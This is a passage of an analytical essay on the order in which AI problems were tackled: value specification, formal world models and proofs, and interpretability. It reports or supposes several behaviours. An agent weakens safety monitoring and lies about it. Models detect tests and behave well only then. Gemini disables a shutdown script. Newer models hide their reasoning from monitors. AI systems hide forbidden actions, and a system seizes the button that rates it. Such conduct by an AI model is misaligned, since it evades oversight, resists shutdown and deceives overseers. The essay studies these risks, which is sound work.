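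Soares concluded that specifying values correctly by hand was "difficult if not impossible". Nobody can write down a rule for recognising cats in a video either, so engineers train a program on examples instead. Soares proposed treating values the same way, by giving a system outcomes that people have labelled as good or bad and having it learn from them how to judge other outcomes. AI researchers had already moved from knowledge engineering to machine learning in medical diagnosis and language.

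Soares expected learning values from labelled examples to be difficult. People might label many examples of happiness and suffering but not think to include a smiling doll, so the system could learn that anything that looks happy is valuable. Ideally the system would notice this gap and ask about it, but it might ask about irrelevant details first. Soares imagined a system that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second about elevation, and asks whether people need brains only after its programmers have lost interest.

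Language models have largely removed that last difficulty, because the human writing they are trained on contains plenty of evidence that people care more about brains than about the wind.

### Understanding, specification and motivation

The later dispute about language models is confusing because it involves three problems that sound alike:

- **Understanding:** The system has an accurate picture of what people value.
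- **Specification:** People have a standard, perhaps obtained from the system, that they can use to tell good outcomes from bad ones.
- **Motivation:** The system acts on that standard.

Suppose an experienced editor knows exactly what makes a good article. Her employer doesn't benefit from her knowledge if she refuses to discuss it, but has a usable standard if she marks other people's drafts reliably. Whether she writes good articles herself when nobody is checking depends on her motivation.

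In his 2015 paper, Soares distinguished understanding a goal from being motivated to pursue it. He wrote that people know natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but use contraception anyway. A machine could likewise understand its designers' intentions without pursuing them.

### Barnett's argument

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued in five steps that GPT-4 had largely supplied the specification and that MIRI should therefore become more optimistic.

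1. MIRI never claimed that a superintelligence would fail to understand human values.
2. It did claim that specifying them would be hard, and treated this as a separate problem from getting a machine to care about them.
3. GPT-4 can tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person, and people can read its answers.
4. Ordinary human judgement is a fair standard to require.
5. Specification is therefore easier than MIRI suggested, which makes alignment as a whole look somewhat easier.

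For the second step, Barnett cites a 2017 talk in which Soares discussed the Disney film *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI, and explained that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett's claim is also supported by MIRI's second agenda, in which Taylor et al. (2016) name "specifying the right kind of objective functions" as one of two major technical obstacles to alignment.

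In the third step, Barnett argues that GPT-4 does more than understand human values. It gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what people meant rather than what they literally said, whereas a system that only understood human values might lie about them or say nothing. Barnett based this on general experience with the model, not a formal test, but it is hard to dispute for everyday cases. For example, GPT-4 would tell anyone who asked that the exploding building was a bad way to rescue someone's mother.

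For the fourth step, Barnett points out that Yudkowsky's essay was about capturing the judgements the wisher would make. It didn't require a moral theory better than anything people have.

Barnett thought the complexity of value showed only that machines would have to learn values, and that this was weak evidence about how hard alignment is when machines learn nearly everything. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values or that alignment is easy.

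### MIRI's replies

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people approve of. He thought the complexity of value mattered because it gives designers more to get into a machine's preferences and makes mistakes easier. He compared GPT-4's good predictions to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be a real part of the machine but don't solve the main problem. In May 2024 he added a note to the top of his 2007 essay saying that the essay had never been about what an AI could understand.

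Rob Bensinger, a longtime MIRI staff member, asked why an AI system should consult a model about what is good when it could already ask a person. One practical reason is that a model can judge thousands of steps in a long task, which no person has time to do. But his question does show that having a good judge available doesn't make a system obey it.

Soares's reply is the most direct challenge to Barnett's fourth step, that ordinary human judgement is a high enough standard. He agreed that GPT-4 could handle an ordinary dilemma, such as what to do when a woman in labour needs to get to hospital and the car has a flat tyre. But he thought the hard part of specification was finding concepts that are still good when a very powerful system optimises for them. In his view, even that was less than a fifth of the alignment problem, and most of the rest was how to point a system at any chosen goal.

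Barnett complained that his critics were mostly rebutting a claim he had disowned. When the argument resumed in 2024, he added that a usable standard also makes it easier to give a system the right motivation. He argued that designers no longer have to make a system care about something as complicated as human values, because they can connect it to a program that rates outcomes and make it care about the ratings. Yudkowsky answered that any such program has to exist somewhere in the physical world. If the ratings come from a person pressing a button, a capable system might drug the person or build a robot to take over the button. Barnett was more optimistic that supervisors could stay in control, because judging work is usually easier than producing it and other software can help them.

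Barnett has the better case about the history. MIRI's agendas list specification among the main problems, and GPT-4 made a large part of it easier. But MIRI's leaders didn't invent their answer afterwards, since Soares had written in 2015 that understanding wasn't enough. His demand for a standard that stays reliable under powerful optimisation also predates GPT-4. Hibbard's recogniser would have worked well on ordinary faces and failed only when another system searched for whatever scored highest.

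ChatGPT's flattery in 2025 is evidence for that worry. The user ratings behind it were sensible enough as judgements of single answers, but failed when OpenAI trained the model harder on them. This specification failure occurred even though the model could easily have explained why flattery is a poor substitute for honest advice. OpenAI's quick reversal also supports Barnett's view that people can often judge the results well enough to correct them.

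### A mistake about order

Barnett quotes Bensinger as conceding that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted "GPT-3 or GPT-4 levels of NLP [natural language processing] ability so early". They had not expected machines to become so good with language before matching people in science generally.

In 2010 Yudkowsky approved of another commenter's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny would be only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. If so, the first machine that could understand instructions would arrive shortly before one powerful enough to ignore them. Researchers would have almost no time to use the first to help align the second, so they would have to work out in advance how to convey human values to a system that couldn't yet understand language. Barnett suspects that this expectation made specifying values seem harder than it was.

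Bensinger disagrees, saying that MIRI never considered poor language ability a major reason why alignment is hard. He regards the surprise as a correction to MIRI's forecasts. Even if he is right, the mistaken forecast affects which problems to work on first. Researchers have now had several years with systems that understand ordinary instructions and are still weak enough to study. A researcher who foresaw this in 2010 would have had less reason to work on formal methods for teaching values from labelled outcomes, and more reason to prepare experiments on whether systems act on what they understand.

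Lenat had also expected machines to learn language late, after people had written down common sense. He was wrong about what machines need before they can learn to read, while MIRI was wrong about what else machines would be able to do by the time they could read. MIRI's mistake does not affect the argument about motivation.

### Writing values in prose

Developers now describe good behaviour in ordinary language, which would have been useless with the Outcome Pump. Anthropic's early constitution for its Claude models was a list of short principles. In training, a model criticised its own answers using a principle of this kind and rewrote them, and Anthropic then trained the model on the improved versions. In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution, which explains how the company wants Claude to behave and why.

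The new constitution generally favors good judgement over strict rules. One of its examples is a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when someone discusses an emotional topic. Following the rule even when it doesn't help the person might teach Claude that protecting itself matters more than the person it is talking to. Unlike many of MYCIN's rules, the constitution's guidance comes with reasons, partly so that Claude can handle cases its authors did not foresee.

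A few absolute prohibitions remain, including one on helping people make weapons capable of mass casualties. These are closer to Weld and Etzioni's constraints, but they too are written in English and need a reader who knows what the words mean.

The constitution is fairly good evidence that language models have made specification easier. Anthropic can write "honest" in it without defining honesty for every situation, because the model has learned a great deal about how people use the word. Anthropic still has to decide what to ask for. It plays the role for Claude that the "czar" played for MYCIN, but on questions where people disagree much more deeply than they do about antibiotics.

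Claude's constitution isn't evidence that Claude is motivated to follow it. Anthropic uses the constitution in training, for instance by having Claude write conversations in which it is relevant and rank possible answers by how well they fit it. Anthropic also asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, because training is imperfect and a model might end up with bad values without realising it. This precaution is sensible, but it relies on the same training.

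Yudkowsky and Soares remain unconvinced by this approach. *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier to care about human concepts?*, from the online material for their 2025 book, accepts that human concepts might get mixed into what drives an AI. But it argues that English words don't make a good set of drives for a superintelligence, and that "caring in exactly the right way is a narrow target".

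One argument for this view is that training corrects beliefs more thoroughly than preferences. A system with false beliefs about chemistry will make bad predictions, and the same faulty reasoning will probably hurt it in other subjects, but a system with the wrong preferences can still be excellent at chemistry. A critic in the discussion of Barnett's post replied that developers can penalise bad behaviour in as many training examples as they like. That should work in situations similar to the examples. It gives less assurance about a system that behaves well in training so that its developers won't change it, or one that later faces choices unlike any in the examples.

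### Permission to weaken the monitoring

The three problems can be hard to tell apart. Suppose, for example, that a company gives an AI agent a routine instruction, and the agent takes it as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. When somebody asks, the agent falsely denies having done so.

This would be only weak evidence about specification, since anyone at the company could recognise the behaviour as unwanted. It could be a failure of understanding, if the agent misjudged what the instruction allowed. It could also be a failure of motivation, if the agent had enough information to recognise that it lacked permission but put finishing the task first. The false denial would make a failure of motivation somewhat more likely, though language models also make false statements about their own actions by mistake.

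Researchers could give the same model the instruction and the proposed change in a fresh conversation and ask whether the instruction permits the change. If it reliably answers no, ignorance of what people wanted is a much less plausible explanation for what the agent did.

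## Formal world models and full explanations of neural networks

Asking a model whether an instruction permits some action helps only if the model answers honestly. Researchers who don't want to depend on its honesty have tried to prove that a system's actions are safe whatever its goals are, or to identify those goals by examining the network. The first approach needed a formal description of the world, and the second, at its most ambitious, needed a complete explanation of the network, both hard to produce. Between late 2025 and the end of 2026, prominent groups working on each approach changed their plans.

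### A tank, a valve and a proof

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) defines "guaranteed safe AI" as a family of approaches with three components. The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* produces a proof that the system will meet the specification, or at least an upper limit on the probability that it won't. Either guarantee assumes that the world behaves as the model describes.

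Suppose an AI system fills a 100-litre water tank, and decides once a minute whether to open the valve.

- World model: An open valve adds at most 5 litres a minute, and a closed one adds nothing. People draw off between 0 and 3 litres a minute.
- Safety specification: The tank never holds more than 100 litres.
- System: It opens the valve only if the tank holds less than 90 litres.

The verifier has to check two cases. If the tank holds less than 90 litres, the level will still be below 95 after a minute with the valve open. If it holds 90 or more, the valve stays closed and the level can't rise. A tank that starts empty will therefore never reach 95 litres, let alone 100.

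The world model gives a range for water use instead of predicting when people will want water, and the proof has to hold for every pattern of use within that range. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend treating human behaviour this way because they doubt that anyone can build a model of it that is both accurate and understandable.

Verification doesn't require understanding the system either. If a neural network controls the valve, engineers can put a simple program, called a *gatekeeper*, between the two to keep the valve closed whenever the tank holds 90 litres or more. The same proof then covers the combination, however strange the network's decisions are.

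The proof doesn't cover a neighbour who puts a garden hose in the tank, because the world model contains no hose. Dalrymple and colleagues show how to allow for such gaps. If the model has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong in any minute, the guarantee holds for n minutes with probability at least (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ. That is 99.86 percent for a day but only about 59 percent for a year, so even a very good model gives a rather weak guarantee over a long period.

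### Why testing might not be enough

Dalrymple and colleagues think developers of sufficiently dangerous systems should have to provide a quantitative guarantee of safety, and they expect this to require a world model. Testers can miss flaws. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users still found ways around its safeguards within a day of release. A system might also recognise a test and behave well only during the test, in which case more tests of the same kind won't help.

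This is a claim about what to work on first. One of the paper's supporting examples is that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of engineering later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade. The example shows that theory makes bridges much safer, but not that it has to come first, since people used bridges before they had the theory and engineers could learn from the collapses. Theory has to come first only if some failures are too serious to learn from, which is what Dalrymple and his co-authors fear about advanced AI.

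### Who writes the world model?

The definition of guaranteed safe AI requires the world model to include all potential future effects that bear on the specification. McCarthy's followers encountered a version of this requirement in the frame problem, and Weld and Etzioni had to assume it was already satisfied for their planner to work. Engineers can write an adequate model by hand for an aircraft controller, which works in a well-understood setting. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that engineers can do the same for an economy or an ecosystem, and the 2,000 person-years of hand entry that went into Cyc are a good reason to agree.

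To get around this, they propose that machines do most of the writing. A language model could write the world model as a *probabilistic program*, which is code that calculates how likely various outcomes are, and human experts could then audit it. For the tank, the language model might read plumbing manuals and old maintenance records, then add rain, leaks and perhaps the hose. Another method is to learn many candidate models from data and give more weight to those that fit the data better. The verifier can then take into account that several of them may be right.

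Auditing what a machine has written should be much faster than getting each rule from an expert. But an auditor will spot a wrong number more easily than a missing component, so unforeseen cases remain a problem. Dalrymple and colleagues expect predictive accuracy to be one of the main difficulties.

They also answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model. They argue that an AI system that can carry out elaborate and dangerous plans must be good at predicting the world, so if such systems are possible, good enough world models are possible too. That doesn't quite follow, because a dangerous system needs to find only one way to cause harm, while a world model used for safety has to account for every way. The dangerous system's own model might also be one that no human could audit.

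Their other answer is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but a weaker reason to trust the resulting proof. Sun (2026) points out in *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence* that an inference can be correct about a model and still fail in reality, because reasoning cannot restore a distinction that the model left out.

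### What ARIA planned and what it dropped

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, put £59 million towards Safeguarded AI, a programme to try some of this, with Dalrymple as its first director. Ammann's revised thesis for the programme, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), summarises the original plan from early 2024. ARIA would show that leading AI systems could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and use this to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through verifiable gatekeepers. One part of the programme would build the tools, another would develop the machine learning, and a third would apply the results.

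ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025), a call for proposals published in June, offered £18 million to a single team to lead the machine-learning part. ARIA cancelled the competition before choosing a winner. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published in November, Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had also exceeded expectations for the last four or five models. He now thought that general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the necessary skills without ARIA's help, and that he would probably reject all the applicants. When he mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, the officer suggested stopping the competition immediately.

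ICOT's engineers had seen general-purpose processors improve in much the same way, but they kept building specialized ones. ARIA changed its mind in about five months and moved the £18 million to the tools. The change was easier because nobody had yet spent the money or hired a team.

ARIA later went further, dropping a planned call for applications in physical systems and turning to cybersecurity. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, explains that AI had advanced fast enough to falsify the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk systems openly available. If anyone can use such a system directly, a gatekeeper protects only the people who choose to have one. Ammann, who has taken over as director while Dalrymple stays on as an adviser, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, for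 example by helping people build software that is hard to attack. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

ARIA has therefore kept the formal tools but changed their purpose. In 2024 the guarantees were a condition for putting powerful AI to work, but by 2026 they were a way to protect people from AI that was already available. ARIA made these changes because of the pace of AI progress and the state of international politics, not because it had tried and failed to model an open-ended environment. The changes are not evidence about whether good world models are possible.

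Its earlier application projects suggest how much traditional knowledge engineering the original plan involved. One team that wanted to use AI to manage pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 people who work in them and built mathematical models of what they do. ARIA has let such projects run to their scheduled end.

### 180 million lines of proof

Cybersecurity is a good subject for formal methods because people designed the world the model has to describe. A processor comes with a published specification of what each instruction does, but nobody has written anything comparable for a hospital ward.

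Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported the largest demonstration so far of what AI can do in this setting. Working with Theorem, a formal-methods company, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. In the process, Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs open-source software on automatically generated inputs to find any that make it crash. The title of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, gives the length of the proofs.

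EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs about 239 entry points, small test programs that each pass an input to a library. Claude proved that each program will exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of its own internal checks. Ordinary testing could try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, because an input near that limit contains about 500 million bits. Here the world model is a formal description of a RISC-V processor running Linux, the safety specification is a normal exit, and the verifier is a program that checks proofs.

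The proofs come to about 750,000 lines per entry point, far more than anyone will read, but a small, verified checker makes reading them unnecessary. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, had forecast that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream, partly because it hardly matters if a language model makes things up while writing a proof. The checker rejects every invalid attempt, and the model tries again. Verifying a single substantial program had previously taken experts years. For this kind of property, machines have largely removed a bottleneck similar to the one Feigenbaum described.

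The checker gives no such protection against a poor specification. An image library that turned every photograph upside down could still exit normally each time. The proofs also don't cover larger inputs, other kinds of processor, or any use of a library that the test programs don't exercise. More importantly for alignment, they don't cover how the software affects people, so someone could still use a flawless library to send threatening letters.

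Unlike "crash" on a processor, "harm" has no exact meaning in the open world. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that proving a chatbot never gives harmful advice would take a very detailed world model, because whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on all sorts of facts. Telling someone to stop taking a medicine, for example, may save one patient and kill another. Dalrymple and colleagues rank safety specifications from level 0, which is having none, to level 7, which encodes everything people might want in every context. Level 7 is close to what Yudkowsky thought the owner of the Outcome Pump would need. Claude's constitution resembles level 2, where a learned system interprets a specification in ordinary language. The 2026 software proofs are roughly level 3, because they use a limited property that people can state formally.

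As proofs get easier to produce, the specifications and assumptions behind them matter more, and Ammann wants people to audit these especially carefully. ARIA's programme therefore includes tools to help people express goals and requirements when their knowledge is partial, spread among several parties or hard to put into words, a task similar to that of Feigenbaum's knowledge engineers. Sun expects symbolic methods to survive mainly as the language people use to tell learned systems what they want and check whether they got it.

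The chatbot's developers could instead require that it never give advice it *believes* is harmful. They would then not have to model every patient, but they would need a reliable way to find out what a neural network believes.

### The case for understanding everything first

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to explain a network by its internal parts. With a complete explanation, someone could trace an answer back through the network's units and connections, and predict what the network would do in untested situations. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes at length from a 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues, who compare the work to turning a compiled program back into source code that people can read.

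The case for fully explaining neural networks is that people can't otherwise trust a powerful model with anything important. A model that behaves well in tests may have detected that it was being tested, and its statements about itself may be false. Its internal workings would show what it is actually doing, but a partial explanation of them might omit the one part that matters.

Researchers have rarely made the claim this strongly. Elhage and colleagues wrote only that reverse engineering "could potentially provide a more systematic approach" to safety problems. The last step of the argument is also doubtful. Banks trust cashiers without understanding their brains, because the banks count the money and limit how much each cashier handles. But banks also have long experience of what cashiers are like, and nobody has that experience with a new kind of AI system.

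Researchers started with single neurons, the simple units that make up a network, but many neurons seemed to do several unrelated jobs. The most famous example, according to Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained a second model, often a *sparse autoencoder*, to rewrite the network's activity as a combination of a few items from a very long list, hoping that each item would correspond to one concept.

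### Google DeepMind's change of plan

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) explains why the team then gave up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. The team had measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could reproduce a network's activity using only a few features at a time. The error shrank, but the team couldn't say what that improvement was useful for.

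The team learned more from practical tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built from an autoencoder's features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but it mostly didn't. Autoencoders were also disappointing at making a model forget things. They were more useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a hidden goal or an internal signal of whether the model knew anything about a particular person.

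Meanwhile, a much simpler method, which researchers call *steering*, had solved part of an urgent problem. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0 percent. This result was misleading, because the model had become better at noticing that it was being tested and then choosing the most ethical action. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a pattern in the network's activity associated with noticing a test, and subtracted it while the model was running. Misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8 percent. Autoencoders did no better than steering.

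Lindsey's team learned that the test scores were misleading while understanding only a small part of the network, which counts against the argument for full understanding. But the subtraction only partly removed the model's suspicion that it was being tested, so the true rate without that suspicion could be different.

DeepMind's team now starts from a concrete safety goal and picks a "proxy task", a measurable task on today's models that should show progress towards that goal. It tries the simplest methods first and aims to know within two weeks whether a new direction is working. For example, when Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, the team began by reading the model's written reasoning. The model seemed confused by instructions both to finish some maths problems and to allow the shutdown. Gemini always complied once the team made clear in the prompt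 that shutdown took priority, so the team didn't need to look inside the network.

The team has replaced the goal of full understanding with a series of smaller tests, mainly because its most promising tool did poorly on practical tasks while simpler ones did well. Neel Nanda, who led the change, and his colleagues do not want everyone to follow them, and they accept that more ambitious work might succeed with enough time. In an interview introduced by Wiblin, Nanda is more pessimistic and says the most ambitious vision is probably dead.

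### Giving up too early?

One commenter on DeepMind's post objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, let alone promised results within ten years. Researchers who consider only work with foreseeable benefits may therefore miss the most important discoveries. The same commenter complained that much of the AI safety field no longer aspires to solve misalignment. Another replied that nearly all progress is incremental and small improvements can add up to a large reduction in risk. Nanda and colleagues grant that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but think too many already do, because they enjoy it.

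*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) objects more specifically that if interpretability methods must beat easier ones at every task, the methods that survive will be those that won the comparison, whether or not they helped anyone understand the model. The shutdown experiment illustrates the risk. Reading Gemini's reasoning was the right choice when the reasoning was informative, but a field that always uses the easiest method may have little else ready when that method stops working.

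Nick Cammarata, who worked on some of the field's founding papers and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks researchers abandoned the ambitious goal because they misread the evidence.

In October 2026 Cammarata argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for the tangled neurons of early image models. With some ordinary improvements to the design of one such model, and no change to its size or training data, he could easily interpret at least 99 percent of the neurons in its last layer, where he had once been able to interpret almost none. He thinks that a neuron that seems to detect a jumble of things usually started by detecting one thing and then came to detect related ones. For instance, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

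He also gives preliminary figures for a language model, Qwen3-32B. He estimates that roughly 90 percent of its neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, and that he doesn't yet understand 2 to 4 percent. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

If these figures are right, some groups may have given up on full understanding just as it was becoming more feasible. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and admits that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. testingthewaters, who admires the work, points out that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether it applies to models with unpublished designs. Even if researchers know what most neurons respond to, they still have to work out how billions of connections between them produce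 a decision.

### Anthropic's shorter deadlines

Anthropic's interpretability team had spent years trying to understand networks fully by breaking them into components and describing how these work together. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but Lindsey mostly explains the change by Anthropic's need for interpretability sooner.

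The first is that reading what a model writes may stop being a good way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The method that explained Gemini's behaviour with so little work could therefore fail on newer models. The second is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what was happening inside a model when it acted, and they can't wait for a complete theory of neural networks.

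So Anthropic has postponed full understanding because the need for partial understanding became urgent. Its newer tools are meant to translate a network's internal activity into words. One of them, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts that a model represents partway through its calculation. For example, if someone asked a model for the capital of the country where Mount Fuji is, such a tool might show "Japan" in the middle layers before the model answered "Tokyo". Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens by sorting the network's activity into groups and discarding those that gave poor readings, which made it more reliable at identifying the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

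Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that turn a neural network's activity into text, though Lindsey considers them too unreliable to be a primary line of defence. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that such tools can describe thoughts the network never had.

Older methods have a similar weakness. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found signals that seemed to track human emotions. They had run so many statistical comparisons, without correcting for the number, that some were bound to look meaningful. Several popular interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues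 want researchers to test every explanation against explicit alternatives. A monitor whose reports were as convincing for a random network as for a trained one would fail that test.

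## What the cases share, where they differ and how much they prove

The table compares eight attempts to put one problem ahead of the rest.

| Problem put first | Dependence claimed | What overtook it | Outcome | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting knowledge out of experts | Practical | Learning from records and text | Expert-level advice on narrow tasks, high upkeep | Rules inside ordinary business software |
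| Describing change in logic | Logical | Programs that update a list of facts, then learning | A solution that few people still needed | Formal planning, the question of side effects |
| Encoding common sense (Cyc) | Practical, often stated more strongly | Language models | About 30 million assertions, no independent learning | Some commercial systems |
| Fast logical inference (Fifth Generation) | Practical | General-purpose processors, then neural networks | Speed target met, little use | Trained researchers, ideas about concurrent programming |
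| A theory of ideal agents | Strategic | The study of trained models | MIRI stopped; the claim remains open | Concepts such as corrigibility |
| Specifying human values | Strategic | Language models, for everyday judgements | Easier than expected, but open for very powerful systems | The distinction between understanding and motivation |
| Formal world models | Strategic | Nothing yet | ARIA turned to cybersecurity | Tools for writing and checking proofs |
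| Full explanation of neural networks | Strategic | Simpler methods, for some safety tasks | Two leading teams chose nearer goals | Tools for reading and steering models |

The first four rows come from symbolic AI and the last four from alignment, and the entries in the second column split the same way. Progress in building AI doesn't refute strategic claims, so an alignment programme could resemble Cyc in every other respect and still be right about what has to come first.

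### Four patterns

Four features come up often enough in these histories to look like warning signs. The entries below are rough judgements, and people who know a case well might change some of them.

| Case | Reasoned from the limits of current tools | Measured internal progress | Named no result that would change the plan | Problem returned in another form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert systems | Yes | No | Unclear | Yes |
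| Change in logic | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Cyc | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Fifth Generation | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Ideal agents | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Human values | Partly | No clear measure | Yes | Yes |
| World models | Partly | Too early | Partly | Too early |
| Full explanation | Partly | Yes, until 2025 | No | Too early |

The case for each of the four symbolic projects rested on what existing tools could not do. Lenat's programs ran out of discoveries, and ICOT's planners thought conventional computers too slow for the inferences they wanted. Such reasoning was often sensible at the time. Sun argues that symbolic methods dominated computing because memory, processing power and data were scarce, so programs had to use drastically simplified descriptions of the world and infer some of what was left out. Problems arose when the scarcity eased but the plans stayed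 the same. MIRI's agenda doesn't fit this pattern, because Soares deliberately removed the limits by imagining a computer the size of Jupiter. The arguments for world models and full explanation do start from a weakness of present-day testing, but a system that behaves well only when it recognises a test would be a problem for better tests too.

Expert systems are the clearest exception to the second pattern, because outside specialists rated MYCIN's prescriptions in a blind evaluation. But the evaluation didn't test whether doctors would use the program, and the project failed because they didn't. An outside test therefore protects a plan only if it covers the step most likely to go wrong.

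The third pattern fits the recent cases worst. Google DeepMind's team changed direction after its prediction about autoencoders failed, and ARIA quickly dropped its competition, though for reasons it had only partly stated beforehand. McCarthy did say that logic would be defeated by a much better approach that wasn't logic in disguise, but that allowed him to carry on until somebody else had built one. In the dispute over human values, Barnett and MIRI still disagree about what MIRI had predicted, an argument that a few written forecasts would have shortened considerably.

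Nearly every case old enough to judge fits the fourth pattern. That is a reason to distrust the pattern, because if a problem is described loosely enough, something like it will always turn up later. The Fifth Generation project is an exception. Engineers still need many processors working in parallel, but they check formal proofs on ordinary computers and have not gone back to building special machines for logic.

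The table also has no comparison group. If projects that got the order right also measured internal progress and named no result that would make them stop, these patterns don't predict anything. It is therefore worth checking for them in a project that met its targets.

### Harpy against Hearsay-II

In 1971 a study group chaired by Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, recommended a five-year programme in speech understanding, which the American defence research agency DARPA then funded. To meet the targets listed in Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, a system had to accept connected speech from many speakers, with a 1,000-word vocabulary and a restricted task, and misunderstand fewer than 10 percent of sentences.

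Newell's group also wanted systems to use many more kinds of knowledge, from acoustics up to meaning. As Huang, Baker and Reddy recall in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (2014), people expected that using the higher levels of knowledge might first require major breakthroughs in AI. This was close to a claim about which problems to solve first, and two systems from Carnegie Mellon University tested it in different ways.

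Hearsay-II had a separate program for each kind of knowledge. One proposed syllables, another words, another phrases, and each posted its guesses on a shared "blackboard" where the others could build on them. A scheduler chose the most promising guess to work on next.

Harpy did most of this work in advance. People wrote a grammar, the possible pronunciations of each word, and rules for how neighbouring words run together. A program then took 13 hours to combine these into a single network of 15,000 points, in which each path was one way of saying a permitted sentence. When somebody spoke, Harpy moved through the network sound by sound, kept every path that scored close to the best one so far, and dropped the rest. If a door slammed during the first word, the correct path could briefly score below others without being dropped.

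*The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues) gives the final results from 1976. The third column is in millions of computer instructions per second of speech, and the fourth is the average number of words the grammar allowed next.

| System | Sentences misunderstood | Computation | Possible next words | Test sentences |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Target | under 10% | about 300 | | |
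| Harpy | 5% | 28 | 33 | 184 |
| Hearsay-II | 9% or 26% | 85 | 33 or 46 | 22 |
| HWIM (Bolt Beranek and Newman) | 56% | 500 | 196 | 124 |
| SDC (System Development Corporation) | 76% | 92 | 105 | 54 |

These figures are hard to compare. HWIM had to choose among about six times as many words as Harpy at each point in a sentence, and Hearsay-II's 9 percent amounts to two sentences out of 22. But Harpy and Hearsay-II did the same task, and Harpy was both faster and more accurate. Erman and colleagues thought Harpy did better mainly because it searched more widely, had better rules for where words meet, and needed so little computation that its builders could test and adjust it far more often.

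The programme fits the first pattern, since the study group reasoned from what existing recognisers lacked, but not the second or third. It measured errors on spoken sentences and set its target five years in advance. This probably mattered, because without an error rate the simpler Harpy might have looked like a sideline to Hearsay-II, which Reddy describes as his group's major research effort of the previous three years. Reddy also credits his group's habit of building "throw-away" systems. One of these, Dragon, was more accurate than the original Hearsay but five to ten times slower, and Harpy combined features of both.

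Meeting the targets still didn't produce a recogniser for ordinary speech. Erman and colleagues expected Harpy's design to have trouble with richer language, and the method that later handled such language came mostly from a company that hadn't entered.

### IBM counts words

IBM attended the programme's meetings but did not compete. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, describes the approach of the group he led there from 1972. Given a recording A, the recogniser looks for the words W that make this product as large as possible:

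P(A given W) × P(W)

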